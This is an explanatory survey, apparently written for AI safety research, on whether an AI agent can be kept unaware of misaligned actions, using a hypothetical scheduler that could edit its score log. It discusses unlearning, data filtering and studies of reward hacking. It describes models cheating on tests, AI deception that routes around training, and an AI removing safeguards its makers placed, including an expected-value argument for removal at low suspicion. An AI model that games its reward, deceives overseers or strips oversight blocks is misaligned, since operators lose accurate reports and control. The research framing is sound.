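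Maco-RL's developers changed the environment instead. They deleted the leaked solutions, kept the test files separate and restored them before scoring, so a model's changes to the tests couldn't affect its reward. The scheduler's designer could similarly compute the midnight score from a second log that the machines write and the scheduler can't change. Trial and error might still lead the scheduler to edit the first log, but the edit wouldn't raise its score.

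## If knowledge is removed from a language model, can the model work it out again?

The models trained by Golechha and colleagues learned about coding exploits by reading documents about them. A developer could delete such documents before training a model (data filtering) or alter a trained model to remove what it learned from them (unlearning). These are the closest practical attempts to make a language model unaware of something, but researchers have mostly tried them on facts, such as those about dangerous biology, rather than classes of actions. A model may recover a missing fact if someone trains it on the subject again, if it reads the fact while working, or if it can infer the fact from what it still knows.

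### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models that had never learned certain biology, by filtering the training data in two stages. They targeted fairly harmless facts that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons, and tested the models' knowledge of them with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts.

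1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. More than 90 percent of documents pass at this stage.
2. A small language model, trained to recognise the subject, reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a threshold.

The whole process takes less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes everything the blocklist flags, which was about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. This discards a lot of harmless text, since the second stage would have kept nearly half of the documents flagged in the final phase.

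O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data, using 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. Ordinary multiple choice was a less reliable test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

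They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the finished models on the same 24,453 documents. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject.

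Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the text in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could cheaply run thousands more. They expect the documents to be the main cost, since the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuine weapons information would be harder to collect. The need for documents is a real obstacle for someone who wants to restore the knowledge and doesn't have the text, but not for a developer who later trains the model on new web pages and forgets to filter them.

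Anthropic tried filtering on its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing scores 25 percent, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

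(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%.

General abilities didn't fall significantly. The effect is modest, but the unfiltered model didn't have much of this knowledge to lose. When Chen and colleagues added a second stage using the classifier that had been best at recognising dangerous text in tests, the filter slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suspect this happened because the real documents differed from the artificial ones they had used to compare the classifiers.

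A filter can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For models of 1.8 billion parameters, it reports a 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine, measured in compute, with little harm to related fields. A filter can be worth using even if recovery remains possible, and by this measure it can greatly increase the compute that recovery takes.

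### Reading the missing fact

Filtering protects much less against facts that the model reads while working. O'Brien and colleagues produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using it, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination of them withstood an attack that both trained the model further on the subject and gave it the abstract.

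The filter left the models ignorant of some biological facts, but they still had the concepts needed to understand a paragraph about those facts. Similarly, if the scheduler's developer removed every document about tampering with logs, the scheduler would still know what a file is and could understand an operator's remark that the log is editable.

For an agent, this result matters more than the resistance to further training. Perhaps nobody will ever train the scheduler on text about log edits, but it reads job notes and files all day, and it may be able to search the web. Resisting ten thousand steps of training doesn't help if one sentence in a job note can supply the missing knowledge. Filtering protects better when that knowledge is long and technical, because a passing remark can't supply it.

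O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this weakness. A company that keeps control of its model could filter out the dangerous knowledge and then let trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it.

### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Filtering means training a new model, so developers would like to remove knowledge from an existing one. They choose a forget set, with the text the model should lose, and a retain set, with text it should still handle well. One common method, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

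Loss = −Loss(forget) + α × Loss(retain).

A loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Training normally lowers it, but the minus sign reverses this for the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. The second term protects other abilities, and α sets its weight. Another method, RMU, disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes text from the forget set. A third method trains the model on wrong answers.

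After any of these, the model may answer badly because the knowledge is gone or because it has become harder to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. A method has removed the answer if the model's weights would have come out no differently, apart from chance, had the other year been correct. If θ is the original weights, U the unlearning method and Y the answer, removal means

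I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used an indirect test.

1. Choose facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

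If retraining on some dates brings back other dates, the weights must still have contained those other dates. In the main experiments, which used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This held for every method tested on knowledge from the model's original training, as long as the method left other abilities largely intact.

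The ratio doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 80 percent on four-option questions, an 88 percent recovery would mean a score of about 70 percent. The retrained model would then have regained about 83 percent of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge. Retraining also did more than teach the model to guess, since a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays scored only 31 percent on the test birthdays after training on the others.

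The invented birthdays also gave the one encouraging result. When Deeb and Roger taught a model these birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35 percent. They suspect that brief extra training stores facts more superficially than original training does, though they tried only one such dataset. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then delete them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

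Passing their test wouldn't prove that the knowledge was removed either. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on some facts might not reveal the others.

Later work has not solved this problem. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported that at most a few hundred steps of further training could consistently defeat existing safeguards in finished models. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests thirteen unlearning methods on models that work as agents, describes a trade-off. Methods that change the weights can badly damage the model's general ability, while methods that only intervene as the model runs, for example by editing its internal activity, preserve that ability but may only stop the model from showing what it knows. *K-Bench* also points out that the methods that change the weights rely on answers to test questions as a sign of what the model still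 knows. That is weak evidence for an agent, because the scheduler could fail a question about a fact and still use the fact when it acts.

### Piecing a fact together

Even if a filter removes every document that states a particular fact, other documents may still contain evidence for it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can put such evidence together during training, without writing out any reasoning.

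The researchers gave five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, each giving the distance or direction between the unnamed city and a known one. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed one, so that no single example would reveal which city it was, and added small errors to the distances.

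One distance places a city on a circle around the known city. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third can rule one out. The model saw each distance in a separate example, so it had to combine distances from different examples. After training, it could often say that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France, and what people there commonly eat. None of the training examples contained questions about these facts.

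The method worked on other subjects too. A model trained only on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. A model trained only on inputs and outputs of an unknown function could sometimes write down the function and compute its inverse.

The scheduler could learn about its score in the same way. A developer might delete every document stating that the score comes from the log, but leave a thousand old logs with each day's score beside them. Those pairs are inputs and outputs of the scoring program. A model that learned the function would know how much one more on-time line adds to the score. But Treutlein and colleagues asked their models direct questions, so their experiment didn't test whether a model would bring up such a discovery unprompted while working.

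This ability was unreliable. The model failed to learn some of the functions, and smaller models did particularly badly with complex patterns. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning than when they trained it on the examples. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two. Both models are now old, so their failures are poor evidence of what a current model would fail to infer.

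Later research has found more things that models can infer from training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes models that use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later examples. It cites work by Betley and colleagues, who found that a model can describe a behaviour it is trained to show without being given a description of it. A filter that removes descriptions of a behaviour can't prevent this if the training examples still show it.

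### Facts that follow from other facts

Scattered evidence can make a removed fact likely, but sometimes the facts left in the model prove it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that should forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Anyone who can still get the model to state that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband can deduce the removed fact from the example's rules.

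Let K be the set of facts the model knows, R a set of rules for drawing conclusions, and U the facts that an unlearning method removes. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains every fact in K and every fact that follows from them by the rules, however many steps it takes. The method has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k is not in Ω(K \ U, R),

where K \ U is what remains after the removal.

Suppose the scheduler should forget that it can raise its score by editing the log. Call this fact q. It also knows three related facts:

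- w: the scheduler can write to the log;
- r: the score is the share of on-time jobs in the log;
- c: the score went up when an operator corrected a line in the log.

Under suitable rules, q follows from r and w, and also from c and w. The developer can delete q and w, or q, r and c. Either choice is a minimal deep unlearning set, because putting back any one of the deleted facts would bring q back. The first choice deletes fewer facts, but it removes w, and the scheduler may need to know that it can write files.

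Wu and colleagues score a method by recall, the share of a minimal set that it has removed. When there are several minimal sets, they use the one that gives the highest share. A method that deletes only q and r has removed one of the two facts in the first set and two of the three in the second, so its recall is 67 percent. The scheduler can still deduce q from c and w. Partial recall may therefore give no protection against deduction.

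They tested four unlearning methods on four models, using 400 family relationships and 300 other facts about 100 invented people, plus 48 rules. When used to remove a single fact, the methods either left it deducible or also removed more than 20 percent of the unrelated facts. The methods worked better on larger models. Because the people were invented, the models had to learn about them in extra training. Deeb and Roger found that in this setting, unlearning can look more successful than it is.

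*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) uses another language model as an opponent that tries to recover a deleted fact from related knowledge. It also accounts for the tested model's confidence in each fact, since a fact the model barely learned can't count as forgotten. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats the problem as a minimum cut in a graph, where points are facts and lines are the inferences between them. The method looks for the set of facts with the lowest total removal penalty that breaks every verified path to the target. In the scheduler's case, it might choose r and c if the penalty for removing w were too high. But any path the search missed stays open, and a stronger model may be better at finding it.

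All this work treats the language model somewhat like the agent in the standard model of knowledge, which knows everything that follows from what it knows. A real language model doesn't draw every conclusion, so it may never infer a fact that it could deduce. A developer who counts on that is relying on the model's limited search, although the original plan was to remove the knowledge.

### How far the results apply to actions

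Facts about how a virus mutates appear in a small number of specialised documents, so a filter can find most of those documents. To change the log, however, the scheduler needs only ordinary ideas, such as files and writing, that it also needs for its work. A filter could remove stories about employees who falsify records, but the scheduler would still have those ideas and would lack only examples that combine them.

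The tests for unlearning have the same difficulty. Deeb and Roger's method needs facts, such as dates, where knowing one doesn't help in guessing the others. They note that it can't test whether a model has lost an ability such as coding, because knowing one piece of code helps a lot in guessing the next. File editing is much more like coding than like a list of dates.

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering had worked much less well for toxic language than for biology. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge.

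On this account, a scheduler's tendency to edit its log is more like rudeness than like knowledge of virology. But if an exploit depends on an obscure bug in one scoring program, and only a few documents mention that bug, filtering out those documents might prevent the model from working out the exploit for a long time.

Chen and colleagues propose filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to cheat, deceive or sabotage. They expect this to make models less capable of such conduct and less inclined towards it. However, experiments on documents about AI behaviour show that capability and inclination can move in opposite directions.

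### What models learn from reading about AI

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary Anthropic report from January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained each model on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described Claude, Anthropic's model, as never cheating to get reward, and the other described it as cheating whenever it could. Both sets discussed reward hacking without showing examples of it.

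The researchers then gave the models tasks that encouraged cheating, along with a private space to write out their reasoning. They counted how often each model cheated and how often its reasoning was about getting reward.

| Model | Documents | Cheats | Reasons about getting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the series | None | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Largest model in the series | Claude never cheats | 3.5% | 2.2% |
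| Largest model in the series | Claude cheats | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Haiku | None | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Haiku | Claude never cheats | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Haiku | Claude cheats | 7.2% | 4.5% |

Reading documents that said Claude never cheats made the largest model cheat less often, but it also made the model think about reward more than four times as often. Those thoughts weren't necessarily about ways to cheat, since some of the documents claimed that serving the user is the best way to earn reward. Even so, a developer who looked only at the model's behavior would have missed the change in its thinking.

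Realistic training to turn the models into assistants mostly removed the effects on behavior. Afterward, models that had read about cheating cheated only slightly more than the others. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues gave models ordinary assistant training and then rewarded them for cheating. All of them began to cheat more, but those that had earlier read that Claude cheats reasoned about reward much more often, so the assistant training had made such reasoning rare without erasing it.

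These effects may be larger than those of ordinary web text, because the researchers used about 92 million tokens of one set and 150 million of the other, all about Claude by name and all at the end of training. One of the models didn't cheat more after it was trained on claims that Claude cheats.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1 percent of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power.

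| Training text | Misaligned choice, situations covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choice, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give a score of 50 percent, so the 45 percent for the model trained on ordinary text doesn't show a preference for misaligned actions. Filtering clearly helped, but adding documents about well-behaved AI helped far more, even in situations those documents didn't cover. Combining the two made little further difference. After assistant training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour still chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

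The test presents the misaligned action to the model, so it measures whether the model is inclined to take it. It can't show whether filtering keeps a model from thinking of the action on its own. Tice and colleagues describe the filtered model as "likely ignorant" of the considerations behind such choices. The more successful documents often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and decides against it. Training on them teaches the model to be like the scrupulous scheduler, which has thought of editing the log and thinks it would be wrong, whereas filtering is meant to produce the unaware scheduler.

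If the scheduler is likely to come across the idea of editing the log anyway, it may therefore be safer if it has read about an AI that considered doing so and left the log alone. *Safety Pretraining* takes a similar approach to harmful text in general, filtering some of it and rewriting some to put unsafe material in a safer context. The evidence for this approach is still limited. Tice and colleagues used small models and two-option questions, and they didn't use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is how the models in the coding experiments learned to cheat.

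They still think filtering can be useful, for example to remove detailed accounts of how overseers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model tell when someone is watching. A forum post, *consider keeping your threat models private*, similarly advises people who write about AI risks to be careful with threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, and to discuss the rest openly. Editing a log to improve a score is none of these, and a model can learn about it from many other sources.

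## Would an agent that reflects on its own thinking keep its blind spots?

An agent may become aware of an action by examining its own thinking, without reading about the action or coming across it by chance. People do this when they ask why a plan keeps failing or why they never considered an alternative. An AI agent needs a similar ability for long, difficult tasks because it has to notice when its approach isn't working. The same ability could make it aware of actions that its designers tried to keep out of its thinking.

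### General skills and a suppressed thought

Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, considers an AI whose designers have trained it not to deceive them, and which has learned to cut off thoughts that lead towards deception. He expects this protection to fail as the AI becomes more capable, for the following reasons:

1. Whether deceiving the designers would help the AI reach its goals is a fact about the world. Training the AI not to think about deception doesn't change that fact.
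2. A capable AI has general skills, such as simplifying a problem, describing it in another format or investigating an unexpected delay. Each skill is useful and harmless by itself.
3. The AI solves new problems by combining these skills in new ways. Designers can't prevent this without crippling it.
4. Training against deceptive thoughts suppresses the forms of those thoughts that came up in training.
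5. As the AI's reasoning becomes more general, it can therefore get the benefits of deception by routes that training didn't cover.

Suppose the scheduler's designers train it to drop any thought about changing the log, though an altered log would still earn a higher score. The scheduler also has a general method for finding bottlenecks. It draws the data centre as a network of numbered points and searches for the change that would most improve the result. If it applies this method to the midnight score, it might find that the best change is to set point 17 to zero, where point 17 stands for the number of late jobs in the log. The scheduler has learned to drop thoughts about logs, but not thoughts about point 17. Its designers could train it to avoid such searches, but it also uses them to find free machines.

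The fourth step is the least certain, because nobody can tell without testing how widely a trained aversion will apply. Soares supports it with an invented story, which he calls fanciful, and argues that any other set of reasoning skills would have some weakness of its own. An AI might instead learn to translate each finished plan back into ordinary terms and check it for deception. Checking for log edits would be easier, because a program can detect whether a command writes to a particular file, however the scheduler arrived at the command. Deception has no fixed pattern that a program could look for.

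Soares also warns against taking early success as strong evidence that the training's effects will last. A simple AI loses little by avoiding obvious thoughts of deception, so the training may seem to work with little harm to performance until the AI can get the same benefits in more abstract ways.

Mark Xu, a researcher at the AI safety organisation ARC, commented on a draft that people who want honest AI mostly plan to train it to report its internal reasoning faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major AI companies who thought penalties might be enough, and that an AI can understand its own reasoning without caring about reporting it. Xu also asked why the AI would use such an elaborate translation to get around its training when something simpler might work. Soares agreed that this was a fair question. He said that if a simple rewording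 is enough, the AI will probably find it sooner, but its designers are also more likely to find it first and train against it.

### Can an agent notice its own gaps?

Soares also claims that an AI that monitors its own work may notice that its reasoning keeps stopping at the same subject. It may then solve the problem in another format, translate the solution back and find that it understands every step. Since it wasn't missing any knowledge, it has reason to investigate what stopped it from thinking of the solution directly.

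This kind of gap is easy to notice because the mechanism stops a thought that has already begun. Other gaps in the scheduler's thinking would leave different traces or no trace at all.

| Why the scheduler doesn't consider editing the log | What it might notice |
|---|---|
| Training makes it drop thoughts about the log | Its reasoning keeps stopping at the same subject |
| Its planning model contains no file commands | Some scores change for reasons its model can't explain |
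| It has no concept of a log | The same unexplained scores, but it can't describe what is missing |
| It has never put the relevant facts together | Nothing, until something leads it to plan afresh |

Training a capable agent to suppress a thought may therefore leave a gap that the agent notices more easily than if it had never been given the concept. A scheduler with no file commands in its model has no half-finished thoughts about files to investigate. The scheduler still has its scores, but it will look into them only if it tries to explain them.

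Soares describes two ways to solve the problem. Designers can ensure that deceiving them wouldn't actually benefit the AI, so that however hard it thinks about doing so, it correctly concludes that it shouldn't. Or they can prevent its thoughts from ever combining in a way that reveals the benefit of deception. He doesn't think the second is impossible, but it would require a deep understanding of the AI's reasoning. Designers would probably have to approve the subjects it thinks about and have experts review each clever new combination of thoughts that sharply raised its expected success. Keeping an agent unaware would therefore take more supervision as the agent became more inventive.

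### Would the agent keep a trained aversion?

An agent that finds the mechanism and can remove it may or may not choose to do so. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) calls a property of an AI reflectively stable if the AI would preserve it when given the choice to modify itself. Commenters on Soares's essay disagreed about whether an aversion to deception could be reflectively stable.

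One commenter thought the AI in the story was bound to fail because it used its intelligence for its engineering task but not for being honest. If it also wanted to be honest, it would look for loopholes in its own honesty and close them. An agent can hold two competing goals without wanting to give up either. Suppose the scheduler divides 100 hours between finishing jobs and keeping accurate records, and its utility is ln(A) + ln(B), where A and B are the hours spent on each. An even split gives about 7.8, while spending 90 hours on jobs and 10 on records gives about 6.8. The scheduler would do worse by its present goals if it stopped caring about records, so it has no reason to remove that goal.

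Another commenter doubted that training against deception would produce such a goal. Designers can reward progress on an engineering task, but they can penalise only the deception they recognise, so they also penalise getting caught. The AI may end up with separate aversions, and treat them as obstacles once it starts to organise its own goals. If thinking about deception is unpleasant for the AI, it may also avoid working out what the penalties were meant to teach it. Rewarding honesty might work better, because it would give the AI a reason to think about how to be honest.

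The utility function shows that an agent with two stable goals is possible, but not that training would create one. An AI also can't endorse a goal on reflection until it can reflect, and by then a wrong goal may be harder to correct.

The scheduler can decide to stay honest, but it can't decide to stay unaware of log edits, because it would have to think of them to make that decision. It could agree to a rule that doesn't name the subject, such as not investigating any topic its operators have sealed, just as a juror can avoid news reports without knowing what they contain. It would then know that it was missing something, and its unawareness would depend on its willingness to keep the rule.

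### A block that could be tampering

A well-meaning agent might still choose to remove such a seal. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a 2024 LessWrong essay, considers an AI that shares its makers' values. To protect it from manipulation, the makers have stopped it from thinking about superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, an example of epistemic exclusion. The AI notices the block and correctly guesses who put it there and why.

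But a hostile superintelligence that had already manipulated the AI would also want a block there, and might pretend to be the makers. The AI can't rule this out, partly because it is too different from people to judge them by analogy with itself. The essay expects the AI to remove the block out of a sense of moral obligation. From then on, its makers have no control over how it protects itself.

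This conclusion depends on what the AI stands to lose. Let p be the probability that the block is the result of tampering, h the harm of leaving a hostile block in place, and b the harm of removing a protective one. Removing the block is better if

p × h > (1 − p) × b.

If the two harms are equal, the AI should remove the block only if p is above one half. The harms could well be similar in the essay's scenario, because the makers added the block to prevent the same manipulation that the AI fears. A small suspicion would then not justify removing it.

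The AI must also be able to notice and remove the block, and must have no better way to check where the block came from. An AI that shares its makers' values could ask them first. The essay's AI can't rely on their answer because it suspects they are impostors. But an AI with that suspicion has the same reason to doubt every other instruction from them, so its makers have a larger problem than one fragile blind spot. The essay gives only one scenario and acknowledges that there are obvious valid objections to generalising from it.

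A less exotic version of the argument needs weaker assumptions. Someone tampering with the scheduler's log would benefit if the scheduler couldn't think about the log. If leaving an attacker's block in place would do 100 units of harm and removing a protective one would do 5, the scheduler should remove the block once the probability that an attacker placed it exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. Agents that have to watch for attackers may often be that suspicious. Like a professor who distrusts a surprisingly generous contract, the scheduler would be reacting to something it couldn't explain. Its operators could reduce the suspicion by giving it a trustworthy way to confirm that the block is theirs, but this would also confirm that there is something it isn't thinking about.

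### Planning again from the top

An agent may also close a gap just by being good at changing plans, without finding any block. Lucassen and colleagues describe how this could undo an AI's alignment. They start from the premise that common methods, such as training on human feedback, don't try to make alignment reflectively stable. Such alignment might be good enough as long as the AI never examines it.

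They picture an agent's plan as a stack, with its highest goals at the top and its next steps at the bottom. The scheduler's stack might be:

- get a high score;
- finish jobs on time;
- move short jobs to machine 4;
- start job 12.

When a plan fails, the agent has to step back, which means dropping some of the lower items on its stack and planning again from a higher one. Lucassen and colleagues propose a rule for when to do so, called counterfactual priority change. The agent should step back when replanning from any item on the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back before then wastes time working out the plan it already has, and waiting longer wastes time on a plan it would abandon if it thought about it.

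An aligned agent could become misaligned if it follows this rule closely and has unstable preferences, meaning that it would change its high-level goals if it examined them. Changing those goals would change what it does next, so following the rule would lead it to examine them.

The same mechanism can expose a blind spot even if the agent's goals are stable. Suppose the scheduler knows that it can write to the log and that its score comes from the log, but has never combined these facts because it always starts planning from "finish jobs on time". If it plans again from "get a high score", it may discover, without any new information, that editing the log would raise its score. If its highest goal were to finish jobs on time, planning again from that goal would not give it this reason to edit the log.

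People are an imperfect counterexample to the idea that reflection removes blind spots. They can be good at revising small plans and still spend years on a degree without asking whether they want it. If AI agents were like this, a blind spot about their larger plans could last a long time. But people tend to question a plan when it fails, and most large life plans don't fail in an obvious way. An agent that does hard research would fail often, so it would have more occasions to question its larger plans.

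In 2024, Lucassen and colleagues looked for the two risk factors in OpenAI models. To test for the first, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations, starting with factoring and switching to the quadratic formula if necessary. They interrupted the written reasoning at intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 recommended a change more often just before it switched, as the rule predicts, but GPT-3.5-turbo didn't show this pattern.

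The result is weak. Different wordings of the question gave substantially different answers, and the researchers had to choose a wording arbitrarily. They also meant to use only equations that can't be factored, but two of the equations they print can be. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly solved one of these, 2x² − 32x + 78 = 0, by factoring before recommending a different approach.

A second experiment tested whether models could revise their choices as they learned. The models chose repeatedly among three options with average payoffs of 50, 100 and 150. None of the models reliably settled on the best option. GPT-3.5-turbo performed worst, and no version of GPT-4 consistently outperformed the others.

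The third experiment looked for cycles of inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which of two cards they would rather have in the game Dominion. GPT-4's answers contained far fewer cycles. When asked whether to remove a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose to keep it.

Lucassen and colleagues conclude that both risk factors increase with capability, but the third experiment gave mixed evidence. GPT-4 was more willing to change inconsistent preferences but had fewer to change. Preferences about cards are also weak evidence of whether a model would stay honest after examining its own honesty. The experiments gave a first method for measuring the mechanism, but their results apply to models that newer ones have long since replaced.

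### Is it always worth finding out?

Decision theory gives a rational agent a general reason to look for information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent maximising expected utility never prefers to ignore free evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose the scheduler has to send a job to machine 4 or machine 5. Using machine 5 is worth 80. Using machine 4 is worth 100 if it is idle and 40 if it is busy, and the scheduler thinks the two are equally likely. Without checking, it values machine 4 at 70 and chooses machine 5. If it can first check whether machine 4 is idle without reducing these values, it uses machine 4 when it is idle and machine 5 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90.

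In general, let e stand for a possible result of checking and a for an action. Good's theorem says that

Σ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e), summed over the results e.

The left side is the expected utility of checking first, and the right side is the expected utility of acting immediately. The left side can't be smaller, because after each result the agent can still take the action it would have taken without checking. The proof assumes that checking doesn't itself reduce utility or affect how well the actions turn out. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the general conclusion false and examines the proof's assumptions.

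Unawareness causes two further problems. The first is that the theorem uses the agent's own picture of what might happen. Suppose machine 4 seems idle half the time, but in half of those cases it is broken and will lose the job, for a value of 0. The scheduler has never considered this. If it checks, it will really average

0.5 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.5 × 80 = 65,

which is less than the 80 it would get without checking. True and free information has made it worse off, because it misunderstands what the information means. Galanis's models, in which a missing concept can limit what an agent knows about other subjects, leave room for such mistakes.

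Second, an agent can't use the theorem to decide whether to look for things it is unaware of, because it would already need to know what there was to discover. Schipper made this argument about players in a game.

Someone who knows all the possible states of the world can still calculate what awareness would be worth to an agent who doesn't. Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, defines this value as the improvement in expected return when a decision maker takes all those states into account. In his model, the value of awareness and the value of information add up to a constant if the best possible result in each state stays the same.

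Suppose the next day is equally likely to bring short jobs or long jobs, and the scheduler has to prepare the machines in advance. If it prepares for only one kind, it scores 100 if that kind arrives and 0 if the other does. It can also use a balanced arrangement, which gives the same score either way. A scheduler that is unaware of long jobs prepares only for short ones and averages 50. An aware scheduler uses the balanced arrangement, and one that also knows which jobs are coming always scores 100.

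| Score of the balanced arrangement | Value of awareness | Value of information once aware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 90 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Awareness is most valuable when the scheduler can prepare for the extra possibility with little sacrifice. Its value also depends on how an unaware agent behaves. Quiggin considers an agent that doesn't distinguish between the two states, so it picks only options that are equally good in both. That agent would already choose the balanced arrangement in this example, so it would gain nothing from becoming aware.

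Quiggin's model covers unawareness of states, not actions. Adding an action is simpler in one way, because an extra option can't make the agent's best choice worse if the agent evaluates that option correctly. If editing the log is certain to raise a scheduler's score from 80 to 100, and the scheduler cares only about its score, becoming aware of the edit is worth 20 points to it. The same discovery makes its operators worse off, because they want an accurate log.

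### What an agent believes after a discovery

When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it needs to revise its probabilities. Ordinary updating works by ruling out possibilities, so it can't add one. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the agent take probability for the new possibility from the old ones in proportion, so the odds between the old ones stay the same.

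For example, the scheduler assigns a 75 percent probability that a job is slow because of a busy network and a 25 percent probability that the cause is a faulty disk. It then discovers that another program might be using the machine and gives this a probability of 20 percent. It splits the remaining 80 percent between the network and the disk in the same 3 to 1 ratio as before.

| Cause | Before the discovery | After the discovery | If it later rules out the other program |
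|---|---|---|---|
| Busy network | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Faulty disk | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Another program | Not considered | 20% | 0% |

The last column follows from ordinary updating, which explains the name of the theory. The rule doesn't determine the 20 percent, and it allows the odds to change if the agent also learns something about the old possibilities. For example, a message that mentions the other program and adds that the network was quiet all day should lower the odds of a busy network below 3 to 1.

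Karni and Vierø define a state as a complete list of what each action would lead to. With two actions and two possible results, there are 2² = 4 states. Adding a third action gives 2³ = 8, because each old state splits into two, one for each result of the new action. The agent divides each old state's probability between the two new states that replace it.

So when the scheduler discovers that it can edit the log, it can keep its old estimate of how well honest work will do. But its old beliefs don't determine how to divide each state's probability between a successful edit and a failed one. Even an operator who knew all of those beliefs couldn't use them to predict how promising the edit would look to the scheduler.

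Karni and Vierø also consider new links between known actions and known results. French doctors in Panama knew about yellow fever and put the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, but they didn't know that the mosquitoes carrying the disease bred in the water. Similarly, a scheduler might know that it can edit the log but assign zero probability to this affecting its score. Ordinary updating would keep that probability at zero, but under reverse Bayesianism, new evidence of the link can make it positive.

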